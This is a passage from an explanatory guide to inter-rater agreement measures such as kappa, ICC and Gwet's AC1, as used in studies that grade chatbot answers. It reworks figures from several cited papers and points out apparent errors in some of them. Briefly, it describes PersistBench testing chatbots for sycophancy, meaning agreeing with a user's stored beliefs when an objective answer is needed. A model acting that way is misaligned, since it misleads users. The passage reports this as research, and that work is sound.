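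ICC for the mean of k raters = answers ÷ (answers + (severity + rest) ÷ k)

The ICC for one rater is 0.23 in the skewed table and 0.92 in the balanced one. These values match the quadratic weighted kappas, and the two measures are usually very close.

Another version of the ICC, for consistency, leaves out differences in severity between raters. If rater B always scores exactly one point lower than rater A, the two never agree, but the consistency ICC and the ordinary correlation coefficient are both 1. The consistency ICC is fine if a study only ranks answers and the same raters score every answer. If different raters score different models, a severe rater can make a good model look bad, so the study needs the version that includes severity.

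Averaging over several raters cancels out some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k raters will be from the ICC for one rater, r:

ICC for the mean = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Feasibility and exploratory assessment of large language models for pediatric dentistry queries* (Khanagar, Al-Ehaideb and colleagues, 2026), three dentists scored three chatbots' answers to 15 questions from parents. The researchers report an ICC of 0.26 for a single examiner, which they call poor, and 0.90 for the examiners' average, which they call excellent. These figures don't match the formula, which gives only 0.78 ÷ 1.52, or 0.51, for the average of three raters when the single-rater ICC is 0.26. Reaching 0.90 would take about 26 raters.

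The study has 27 sets of scores, one for each combination of three dentists, three chatbots and three rating scales. Putting 27 into the formula gives 0.90, so the researchers probably entered all 27 sets as if each came from a different rater. If they did, neither figure measures agreement between the dentists alone, because both also include differences between chatbots and between scales.

Khanagar and colleagues also report the differences between dentists in points, which are easier to interpret. Two dentists' scores could be expected to differ by up to about 1.6 to 1.8 points on a quality scale from 1 to 5, so one dentist could easily give a 3 to an answer that another gave a 4 or even a 5.

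Even a correctly calculated ICC for the average of several raters' grades can hide large disagreements between them. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of German legal reasoning, three reviewers graded each of 45 case solutions. The ICC for their average grade was 0.84, which implies about 0.64 for a single reviewer by the Spearman-Brown formula. The highest and lowest grades for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The average grade is a reasonable basis for research, but a student graded by only one reviewer would have reason to doubt the grade.

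### Randolph's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Cohen's kappa can be very low when scores are skewed, so some researchers use measures that calculate the agreement expected by chance differently. The two common alternatives keep the rest of Cohen's formula the same.

For Randolph's kappa, the expected agreement is 1 divided by the number of levels, as if a guessing rater were equally likely to choose any of them. On a three-level scale this is one third, so 90% agreement gives (0.900 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or 0.85, no matter how skewed the scores are. Randolph's kappa is therefore percent agreement rescaled according to the number of levels in the rubric, including ones that nobody uses. If the researchers had left the unused 0 out of the skewed table's scale, Randolph's kappa would be 0.80. On a five-level scale, the same 90% would give 0.875. With only two levels, the measure is also called prevalence-adjusted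 bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK).

For AC1, the statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that raters guess only on answers they find hard to score, and that widely spread scores are a sign of guessing. If p is the average share of answers that the two raters gave a particular level:

Expected agreement = sum of p × (1 − p) over all levels ÷ (number of levels − 1)

For the skewed table, the expected agreement is ((0.07 × 0.93) + (0.93 × 0.07)) ÷ 2, or 0.065. AC1 is therefore (0.900 − 0.065) ÷ (1 − 0.065), or 0.89. If every answer gets a 2, the expected agreement is 0, because the formula then implies that nobody was guessing. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

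Here are all the results together:

| Measure | What it compares | Skewed | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Identical scores with all scores | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with what the raters' own totals predict | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Linear weighted kappa | The same, counting two-step disagreements twice | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | The same, counting them four times | 0.23 | 0.92 |
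| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Disagreement with that of scores drawn at random | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| ICC, one rater | Variation between answers with all variation | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| ICC, mean of both raters | The same, for the average score | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Randolph's kappa | Agreement with guessing evenly among the levels | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement with guessing on hard answers only | 0.89 | 0.85 |

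### The dispute over skewed scores

Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to trust when scores are skewed. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this problem, now known as the kappa paradox, in 1990.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, had two people check pairs of answers that were meant to be equivalent. The two raters agreed on 92% of the 200 pairs, and both called the answers equivalent in 183 of them. The researchers reported a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918 instead of Cohen's kappa, which they said drops sharply when scores are skewed.

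Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had language models judge the same chatbot answers in six languages. One model's verdicts on whether an answer was a refusal matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00. The researchers argued that high agreement in such cases only reflects how common one label is, and does not show that the judge is reliable.

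Kappa and AC2 can give very different results for the same ratings. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarize legal issues from court judgments in Italian tax cases, and two tax-law experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The experts gave the same score for form (coherence, grammar and use of legal terms) on 78.6% of 28 issues and never differed by more than one point. Kappa for these form ratings was −0.11, and AC2 was 0.98.

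The individual scores can be worked out from the published averages and agreement rates. Both experts gave a 5 to 22 of the 28 summaries. They disagreed on the other six, where one expert gave a 4 to four summaries and the second gave a 4 to the remaining two. With these scores, the experts would be expected to agree by chance on about 22.6 summaries, slightly more than the 22 on which they did agree, so kappa is just below zero.

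Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 the more faithful measure here, and they are clearly right that a kappa of −0.11 does not reflect the experts' shared view that all the summaries were well written. But the ratings also contain no evidence that the experts could agree on which summaries were less well written. On a different criterion, how general the statement of each issue was, they agreed exactly only 64.3% of the time, but kappa with linear weights was 0.40, so the scores did carry some shared information about which issues were better.

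The right measure therefore depends on what the researchers want to claim. Percent agreement and AC1 can both support a claim that nearly all the answers were good. Researchers who use the scores to find bad answers or to compare answers need kappa, alpha or an ICC. Most studies that grade chatbots are meant to compare them, so a low kappa should worry the researchers even when percent agreement is 90%. The raters may still have been careful, since kappa can be low when the answers are almost equally good.

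Kappa is still not enough on its own, because when few answers get a low score, it depends almost entirely on those few. If the raters in the skewed table had agreed on a 1 for two more answers, one from each mixed cell, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.46, but AC1 only from 0.89 to 0.91. Although both tables contain 100 answers, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of −0.09 to 0.56 in the skewed table and 0.76 to 0.94 in the balanced one.

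Sometimes kappa can't be calculated. Both tax-law experts gave a 5 to the description of the outcome for all 28 issues. Expected agreement was therefore 100%, so the formula divided zero by zero.

A simpler approach is to report agreement separately for each level. In the skewed table, the raters gave a score of 2 186 times, and 176 of those scores (95%) were for answers on which they agreed. For a score of 1, the figure is 4 out of 14 (29%). The raters therefore agree on the good answers and mostly disagree on the flawed ones, which no single number in the long table above shows.

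### Skewed scores in the sentence-level study

Bologna and colleagues found that physicians agreed better on the correctness of single sentences (Randolph's kappa of 0.90) than of whole answers (0.74). The choice of measure affects this result, which is one of their main findings. They chose Randolph's kappa because, citing the follow-up to the Med-PaLM study, they considered it better at capturing agreement between experts than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

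Suppose that physicians rate 98% of sentences as correct. Two raters who assign that share of "correct" marks at random will agree at least 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%, of the time. On a three-level scale, this gives a Randolph's kappa of (0.960 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or 0.94, even though neither rater assessed the sentences.

The published averages allow a rough check on the real data. Mean sentence scores across the three sources of answers average about 0.967. If that was also the share of sentences rated correct, raters marking at random at that rate would reach a Randolph's kappa of about 0.90, which matches the reported figure. For whole answers, the mean scores average about 0.877. On the same assumption, random marking would give a kappa of about 0.67, and the physicians reached 0.74.

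So agreement on the whole-answer scores may have exceeded chance by more. This calculation is approximate, because a mean score is not exactly the share of "correct" marks, and the shares differed between sources. But it means the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 could come entirely from the larger proportion of top scores. Since Bologna and colleagues released their ratings, other researchers could settle the question by calculating Cohen's kappa or alpha for both methods.

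### Labels such as "substantial"

Many papers translate kappa into words. The most common labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary and did not derive them from evidence about how much agreement a particular decision requires. A kappa of 0.65 might be good enough for comparing two chatbots over hundreds of questions but far too low for deciding whether one answer about a drug dose is safe to show a patient.

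The labels also don't show which measure was used. The raters in the skewed table have "fair" agreement by Cohen's kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by Randolph's. The HIV study used the same cut-offs from 0.21 up. Its text describes all three kappas as showing "almost perfect" agreement, although the unweighted kappa of 0.799 is "substantial" by the study's own table.

The labels differ between fields and measures. In Terry Koo and Mae Li's widely used 2016 guideline for the ICC, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are "moderate". The ICC and the quadratic weighted kappa are usually almost equal, so the same scores can have "moderate" agreement by the ICC and "substantial" agreement by kappa. Readers can therefore ignore the label and look at the number.

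### What a study should report

Some published agreement figures are impossible, but readers can catch them only if they know the measure's limits. Kappa, for example, cannot be lower than −1. Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, had eight plastic surgeons compare three chatbots' answers to 40 questions from patients. The paper reports kappas of −73.428 for which answer was the most correct and easiest to understand, −22.342 for which one belonged in a patient brochure, and −6.125 for which one was the least helpful or potentially problematic.

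Kappa cannot be lower than −1. It reaches −1 only when two raters never agree and chance predicts agreement half the time, which gives (0 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5). For eight raters, the lowest possible Fleiss' kappa is −1/7, or about −0.14. The researchers call their statistic Cohen's kappa, which compares only two raters. They may have printed a different statistic by mistake, such as an ICC for averaged ratings, which has no lower limit.

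Tabrisi and colleagues interpreted the negative values as disagreement between the surgeons. They also reported a kappa of 0.963 for accuracy, which they described in the abstract as strong agreement. That value is at least possible, but it comes from the same analysis, so it deserves little trust until someone recalculates it from the surgeons' scores.

A table of the raw scores would make such mistakes much easier to find. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 recent papers that used language models as judges and found that most did not explain basic choices behind their agreement figures. They propose a checklist of items to report next to any agreement coefficient:

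- The scale, such as yes or no, an ordinal score or a choice between two answers. For ordinal scores, they recommend a weighted kappa or another measure that takes the order into account.
- What happened to ties and to cases in which a rater couldn't decide. Leaving these cases out, counting them as "not met" and treating them as a separate category can all give different results.
- Coverage, meaning the share of cases that received a usable score.
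- The full table of how often each pair of scores occurred, like the skewed and balanced tables above.
- The level of the calculation: all decisions together, each criterion separately, or one verdict per answer.

The full table is the most valuable item, because readers can calculate nearly every other measure for two raters from it. With more than two raters, researchers can publish a table for each pair or, better, the individual scores.

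The checklist was written for language models, but it works equally well for human raters. Studies with human raters also need to state how many people scored each answer, which papers often leave out. According to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), this number was missing in 36.8% of the cases it examined from language-processing research published between 2022 and 2025, up from 31.1% for 2018 to 2021. A study that reports an ICC should also say whether it is for one rater or an average, how many raters the average includes, and whether differences in severity between raters count as disagreement.

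*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, recommends adding confidence intervals and looking at the patterns of disagreement. The intervals have to allow for related scores. In the HIV study, for example, the 1,375 pairs of scores come from only 275 answers to 55 questions, and a pharmacist who misreads one answer may score it wrongly on several criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch advise estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole answers at random, with all their scores, because drawing single scores makes the interval too narrow.

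Researchers should also calculate agreement before the raters discuss their differences or a third person settles them, as Huang and colleagues did. Agreement after a discussion is close to 100% because the discussion is meant to resolve differences.

Reporting more coefficients does not always add information. For yes-or-no scores from two raters, Rao and Callison-Burch prove that five popular statistics, including the Pearson and Spearman correlations, are always equal. For the skewed table, a short report would be enough: "Two raters independently scored all 100 answers from 0 to 2. They gave the same score to 90 answers (Cohen's kappa 0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.56). Twelve answers received a score of 1 from at least one rater, and two of these received it from both."

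## Why raters give the same answer different scores

Agreement statistics such as kappa measure how much raters differ, but not why. The differences have at least four possible causes. One rater may be stricter than another (a difference in severity). Raters may interpret the rubric differently. The question may leave out facts that each rater then has to guess. Raters also sometimes make mistakes, such as skipping a word.

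Each cause leaves a different pattern in the scores. The examples in this table come from the parent who asked about peanut:

| Cause | Example | Pattern in the scores | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Both raters notice that the answer omits eczema, but one deducts more for it | One rater scores lower on nearly every answer, but both rank the answers in much the same order | Compare the raters' averages on the same answers |
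| Different readings of the rubric | One rater counts vagueness as inaccuracy and the other doesn't | The raters split on one criterion or one kind of answer, usually in the same direction | Ask the raters for their reasons |
| Missing facts | The parent doesn't give the baby's age, so one rater imagines a newborn and the other a one-year-old | Certain questions divide raters, whoever the raters are | Add the facts and have raters score again |
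| Slips | A rater overlooks the word "whole" | There is no regular pattern, and raters contradict their own earlier scores | Have raters score some answers twice |

In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies that offered emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 on a criterion called "Endorse". "Endorse" itself seems harder to apply, since careless experts would probably have disagreed on both criteria. However, the sample was small and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

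Rating times can help identify scoring slips. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), two people scored each answer to a set of Korean questions from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point of each other for 83.85% of answers and more than two points apart for 8.36%. The large gaps often came from raters who gave several answers the same score very quickly, or who took over 1,000 seconds on one answer, when the average was about 150. The researchers suspected carelessness or lost concentration.

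### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models handle medical conversations, uses checklist rubrics in which each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. To test the grading, physicians marked whether answers met criteria on emergency referrals, expressing uncertainty, asking for missing context and other matters.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians using 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer.

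The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in the labels came from each source. Differences between physicians in how often they marked criteria as met explained only 2.4%. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, because some are harder to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

Even a severity share of 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark about 69% of criteria as met, and a physician equally far on the lenient side would mark about 82%. If the first physician graded one chatbot and the second graded another, the gap could easily decide which chatbot scored higher.

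Part of the leftover 81.8% comes from differences between the answers rather than disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model included the physician and the criterion but not the answer. Suppose one answer clearly tells a patient to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't. Two physicians will both mark the criterion as met for the first answer and not met for the second. They agree, but the difference between the answers still adds to the leftover.

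The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in labels comes from disagreement between physicians. About 22% of pairs of physicians disagreed about a case. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half that share, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind, including differences in how strict physicians are, accounts for about 61% of the variation. Differences between criteria account for another 16%. The remaining 23% or so would reflect real differences between answers, which is more than a quarter of the variation that criteria don't explain.

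The rest combines physicians' considered views of particular cases with their slips. Nobody can separate the two, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with their own judgments could account for 20% to 40% of this remainder. They base this on a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category. Their estimate is a guess, since diagnosing a difficult biopsy is a different task from checking whether an answer meets a criterion.

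Yes-or-no labels also don't show how far apart two physicians are. Suppose physicians mark a criterion as met when they think an answer satisfies it at least halfway. Two physicians who put the answer at 49% and 51% would give opposite labels, while two who put it at 51% and 99% would give the same one. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement was a tie.

The physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. They split on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates (below half) but on only 1.9% in the group that passed almost every time, and the fitted curve for disagreement peaked at middling pass rates. Part of this pattern is automatic because the researchers calculated pass rates from the same labels. When one of two physicians passes an answer and the other fails it, its pass rate is 50% by definition. An effect remained in an analysis that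 reduced this overlap, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group process had already classified the question by the kind of uncertainty it involved:

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
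| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that physicians can agree on how to handle an unsettled question, for example by giving a 2 to an answer that admits the evidence is mixed, but can't agree on advice for a baby whose age they have to guess.

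This finding suggests putting the missing facts in the question, or at least telling raters what to assume. But nobody has yet added the facts and had the physicians grade again. Questions with missing context may also come with harder criteria, since the theme of seeking context had the highest disagreement of any in HealthBench, at 30.0%. A separate label for insufficient context alone raised the odds of disagreement by a smaller factor, 1.56. The types of uncertainty in the table explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

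Borgohain and Mariathas tested many other explanations, but these accounted for little of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how much disagreement their questions caused. Criteria that called for value judgments caused slightly more disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

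### Severity on a ten-point scale

Severity was a much bigger problem in *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026). The researchers built a system that answers questions about novels, such as which cough recurs in *Black Beauty* and what it comes to mean. Each question requires facts from chapters far apart. Raters scored the final system's answers to 191 questions that its first version had got wrong.

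Every answer received four scores from 1 to 10. Three came from readers who knew the book and worked alone, and the fourth was a joint score from a panel of four people from a university English department. The two most lenient readers averaged 7.7 and the panel 4.7. The overall mean of 6.48 implies about 5.8 for the third reader. (Different people read different books, so each "reader" here combines two people.)

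The published ICCs show how much severity contributed. The ICC for a single score was 0.29 with severity counted as disagreement and 0.46 without it. Severity therefore made up about 37% of the variation:

| Source of variation | HealthBench | Questions about novels |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2.4% | 37% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | One overall score |
| Differences between answers | Part of the leftover | 29% |
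| Leftover | 81.8% | 34% |

The raters differed in how much they deducted, but some also ranked the answers differently. The rank correlation with the panel was 0.79 for the third reader but 0.51 and 0.60 for the two lenient readers, whose correlation with each other was just 0.31. Sumit and colleagues' conclusion that the raters ranked the answers alike and differed mainly in how much they deducted is therefore only partly true.

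Some of the apparent leniency may have come from an unclear rubric. Raters divided each question into parts and calculated the highest possible score:

Maximum score = 2 + 8 × (parts answered ÷ parts asked)

They then deducted points for flaws, including 1 point for each wrong part. The published instructions don't specify whether a wrong part counts as answered. One question asked why *Persuasion* dismisses a character named Dick Musgrove so harshly before another character arrives, and the system explained a different dismissal. The score is 1.0 out of a maximum of 2 if that wrong answer doesn't count as answered, and 9.0 out of 10, before any other deductions, if it does. The third reader and the panel gave a 1.0, while the lenient readers gave a 6.25 and a 7.5. The lenient readers may have counted the wrong part as answered.

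Several differences between the studies could explain why severity was so much larger here. A ten-point scale lets raters differ more over how much a flaw matters, and the rubric allowed them to deduct anything from 0.5 to 2 points for a partly answered part. A physician in HealthBench could only pass or fail an answer on one specific point, so a strict physician and a lenient one would differ only near the cutoff. The answers about novels also came from questions the system had already failed once, so many probably had flaws that raters could judge differently. With only four scores per answer, one or two unusual raters have a large effect on the estimate. No one has had the same raters use both kinds of scale on these answers, so the size of each effect is unknown.

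### Correcting for severity

Researchers can estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries. For any two neighboring scores, the model assumes:

Log odds of the higher score = answer's quality − rater's severity − criterion's difficulty − difficulty of that step

Suppose an answer's quality is 1 and the last two terms are 0. A rater with a severity of 0 has log odds of 1, or a 73% chance of choosing the higher of the two scores, while a rater with a severity of 2 has log odds of −1, or a 27% chance. After estimating all the terms from the full set of ratings, researchers can compare answers as if the same rater had scored them all. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied such models to hate speech ratings and found that nine language models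 differed systematically from people in severity.

The basic model treats a rater's severity as constant, which doesn't fit the novels study well. The lenient readers averaged 3 points more than the panel, but on the *Persuasion* answer, one of the system's worst, they gave 5.25 and 6.5 points more. Subtracting 3 points would still leave their scores 2.25 and 3.5 points above the panel's. Having the same raters score every language model is a simpler safeguard than adjusting the scores.

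### Two equally defensible scores

Sometimes a single rater can't choose between two scores. The answer "Sometime in the first year, in a safe form" might deserve a 2 for accuracy because it is true or a 1 because it is vague, and a rubric that doesn't mention vagueness gives the rater no way to decide. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most studies still require one score, which hides the rater's uncertainty.

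Raters with identical views can seem to disagree when an answer fits two scores equally well. Suppose two raters both find scores of 1 and 2 equally defensible for 30 out of 100 answers and agree on the rest. If each chooses between the two scores at random, they will give different scores to about 15 answers. If one always chooses the lower score and the other the higher, they will differ on all 30, and the first rater will look more severe.

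*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes each rater as having a set of scores that they would defend after careful thought. A lapse of attention may change that set. The rater then picks one score from it, and the study records only that score.

Suppose ten raters score the same answer, and five give it a 1 and five a 2. They may disagree, with five accepting only a 1 and five only a 2, or all ten may find either score acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't tell these cases apart if each rater gives only one score, even if no rater makes a mistake.

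One solution is to let raters mark every score they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "1 or 2". In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, forcing raters to choose one score could lead researchers to select an automatic grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with these fuller ratings. In simulations for an earlier version of the study, one rating per item with the extra option worked as well as three without it.

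HealthBench's physicians also had to choose between "met" and "not met", so in some of their disagreements both physicians might have accepted either label.

### Training, discussion and adjudication

Researchers usually try to reduce disagreement by training the raters. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026), four laboratory physicians graded three models' interpretations of blood counts. Before grading, they studied guidelines and examples, then practiced on 20 reports until they reached a kappa of at least 0.7.

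In the main study, the ICC for the average of two physicians' scores was mostly good or excellent by the researchers' labels. The lowest was 0.60, for the two junior physicians' ratings of the clarity of GPT-5's answers, which implies an ICC of only about 0.43 for a single physician. Raters can therefore pass a practice test and still disagree considerably later. The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

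Discussion can reveal that raters interpret a rule differently. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) covers chatbots that give mental health support. Seven graduate-level reviewers scored a set of replies, held a workshop about their disagreements and then scored independently again. The reviewers the researchers kept matched three experts' scores 78.8% of the time, although a neighboring score could count as a match on six of the 20 criteria. A fair test of discussion would use new answers in the second round, because raters may remember what the group decided about the old ones.

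Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements, works well for careless mistakes, since the adjudicator can point to the word a rater missed. It is less useful when the rubric allows two scores or the question omits a fact, because the adjudicator then only adds a third opinion. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports agreement measured before adjudication because that figure reflects the rubric itself.

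Some researchers drop disputed answers. Son and colleagues averaged scores that were up to one point apart and excluded answers with larger gaps. Excluding these answers removes many rating mistakes, but it probably also removes the hardest answers, which makes the remaining set an easier test for a model.

Revising the guidelines before experts start practice ratings may save them time. *Thomson* (2026) recommends this order based on experience, without a measured comparison.

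Raters can agree more without scoring more accurately. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric that other models, acting as raters, disagreed on. On a set of summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the models rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Human raters might respond differently, but a training workshop could also teach them all the same mistake.

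### Disagreement as error or information

Many researchers treat disagreement between raters as error. In the health studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, rater subjectivity was one of the main limitations reported. The 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, makes a general case for this view. If a patient's diagnosis depends on which doctor is on duty, at least one doctor is probably wrong, and the same applies to raters who score the same chatbot answer differently. On this view, researchers should train raters better and average more of their scores.

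Some researchers treat disagreement between raters as information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement can reveal ambiguous material, gaps in the guidelines and real differences between people. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every rater's label, so that a model whose answers match those of a minority of physicians can be distinguished from one that is wrong.

Whether disagreement between raters is error or information depends on its cause. Slips and differences in severity are errors, because they carry no information about the answer. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of both, but it won't remove a bias that all the raters share. Disagreement over a missing fact is information about the question, and disagreement over an unclear rule is information about the rubric. In both of these cases, the average may look precise, but the problem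 remains.

Researchers rarely know in advance why raters will disagree, so they should keep the individual scores. In *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety* (Martini, Schluessel and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists in the care of older people rated 50 ChatGPT answers on five-point scales. The median accuracy rating was 4.32. The specialists' agreement on how the answers ranked within each topic was between 0.27 and 0.62, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Like the tax-law experts, they agreed more on how good the answers were overall than on which ones were better.

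The spread of scores matters especially when one rater sees a danger. If five raters score the peanut answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, the mean is 1.6 and the majority score is 2. The 0 might be a mistake, or it might come from the only rater who noticed the whole peanuts. Someone should ask that rater to explain the 0 before averaging the scores.

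## How many levels a scale should have and how they are worded

A scale with fewer levels gives raters less room to disagree, but it also records less detail. Suppose chatbot A gets a 2 on 60 answers, a 1 on 30 and a 0 (completely wrong) on 10, while chatbot B gets a 2 on 60, a 1 on 10 and a 0 on 30. If only a 2 counts as a pass, both chatbots pass 60% of the time, although B gave three times as many completely wrong answers.

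### Merging levels

Researchers often merge levels of a scale after the raters have finished, as Bologna and colleagues did when they reduced five levels to three. Merging can never lower percent agreement, because two raters who gave an answer the same score still match, and some who gave different scores now match too.

Kappa can go up or down, because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance. Here are two imaginary raters who agree on 90 of 100 answers:

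| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 1 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

They always agree on which answers deserve a 0 but often confuse a 1 with a 2. The effect of a merge depends on which levels it joins:

| Scale | Percent agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 90% | 38.5% | 0.84 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 100% | 52.0% | 1.00 |
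| 0 and 1 merged | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |

All ten disagreements were between levels 1 and 2, the only distinction the raters found difficult, so merging those levels would remove them. Merging 0 and 1 would keep all ten and lose a distinction the raters made perfectly.

Kappa also fell in a real study after levels were merged. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. It covered leakage, such as bringing a user's schooling into a health question, and sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for worse failures, and a person scored a sample on the same scale. The researchers then merged the five levels into two by counting 3 and above as a failure.

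| Agreement between person and model | Leakage (52 answers) | Sycophancy (50 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, five levels | 54% | 54% |
| Within one level | 88% | 84% |
| Same verdict, two levels | 79% | 78% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa, five levels | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Kappa, two levels | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The two kappas are comparable because weighting makes no difference on a two-level scale. Percent agreement rose by about 25 points, but kappa fell in both columns. On the five-level scale, a 2 against a 3 is a small disagreement, but after the merge it counts as much as a 1 against a 5.

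### Partial credit in *ResearchRubrics*

*ResearchRubrics* concludes that a checklist works better without a middle mark. Its test has 101 research requests, each with its own 20 to 43 criteria. One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they have a strong technical background and experience in designing tests, not that they specialize in each topic.

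Every criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 are for things a report can't do without, and negative weights are for faults such as false statements and tangents. The grader marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0):

Score = sum of (weight × mark) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a chatbot tells the parent who asked about peanut to start "sometime in the first year, with smooth peanut butter", and a grader uses this short checklist:

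| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the age as around six months | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Names a safe form | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Sends babies with severe eczema or an egg allergy to a doctor first | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests that whole peanuts are safe | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 7.5 ÷ 13, or 0.58. In the two-level version, "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied", so the score falls to 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38.

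The merge removes partial credit for requirements that are only partly met, but it also removes the partial penalty on negative criteria. If the chatbot adds that whole peanuts are "best avoided, though some babies manage them", a grader might mark the last criterion as partially satisfied. The answer would then lose 2.5 points with three levels and none with two.

To test automatic grading, nine experts and three language models marked the same 303 reports from three AI systems. The developers compared the marks using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each kind of mark. F1 combines precision (how often the experts agree when the model gives that mark) with recall (how often the model gives that mark when the experts do). Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 on a two-level scale and between 0.53 and 0.57 on a three-level one. The developers wrote that partial credit "introduces ambiguity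 without improving discriminative power".

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Even a grader that guesses gets a lower macro F1 with three levels than with two. Suppose a model marks criteria at random but uses each mark as often as the experts do. If 20% of the experts' marks are "partially satisfied", the model's precision, recall and F1 for that mark will all be about 20%. The F1 scores for all the marks therefore add up to about 1, so their average is about one half with two levels and one third with three, however common each mark is.

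A rough correction has the same form as kappa:

Adjusted score = (macro F1 − guessing score) ÷ (1 − guessing score)

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, ran a similar comparison for another test of AI research reports. Their criteria ask whether a report covers a particular link between two topics, such as the link between the computer game *Rogue* and permanent death. They compared three models' marks with 3,695 marks that people had reviewed. This table gives macro F1 for both tests, averaged over the three AI systems for *ResearchRubrics*, with the adjusted scores calculated from the published figures:

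| Test | Model grader | Two levels | Three levels | Two levels, adjusted | Three levels, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
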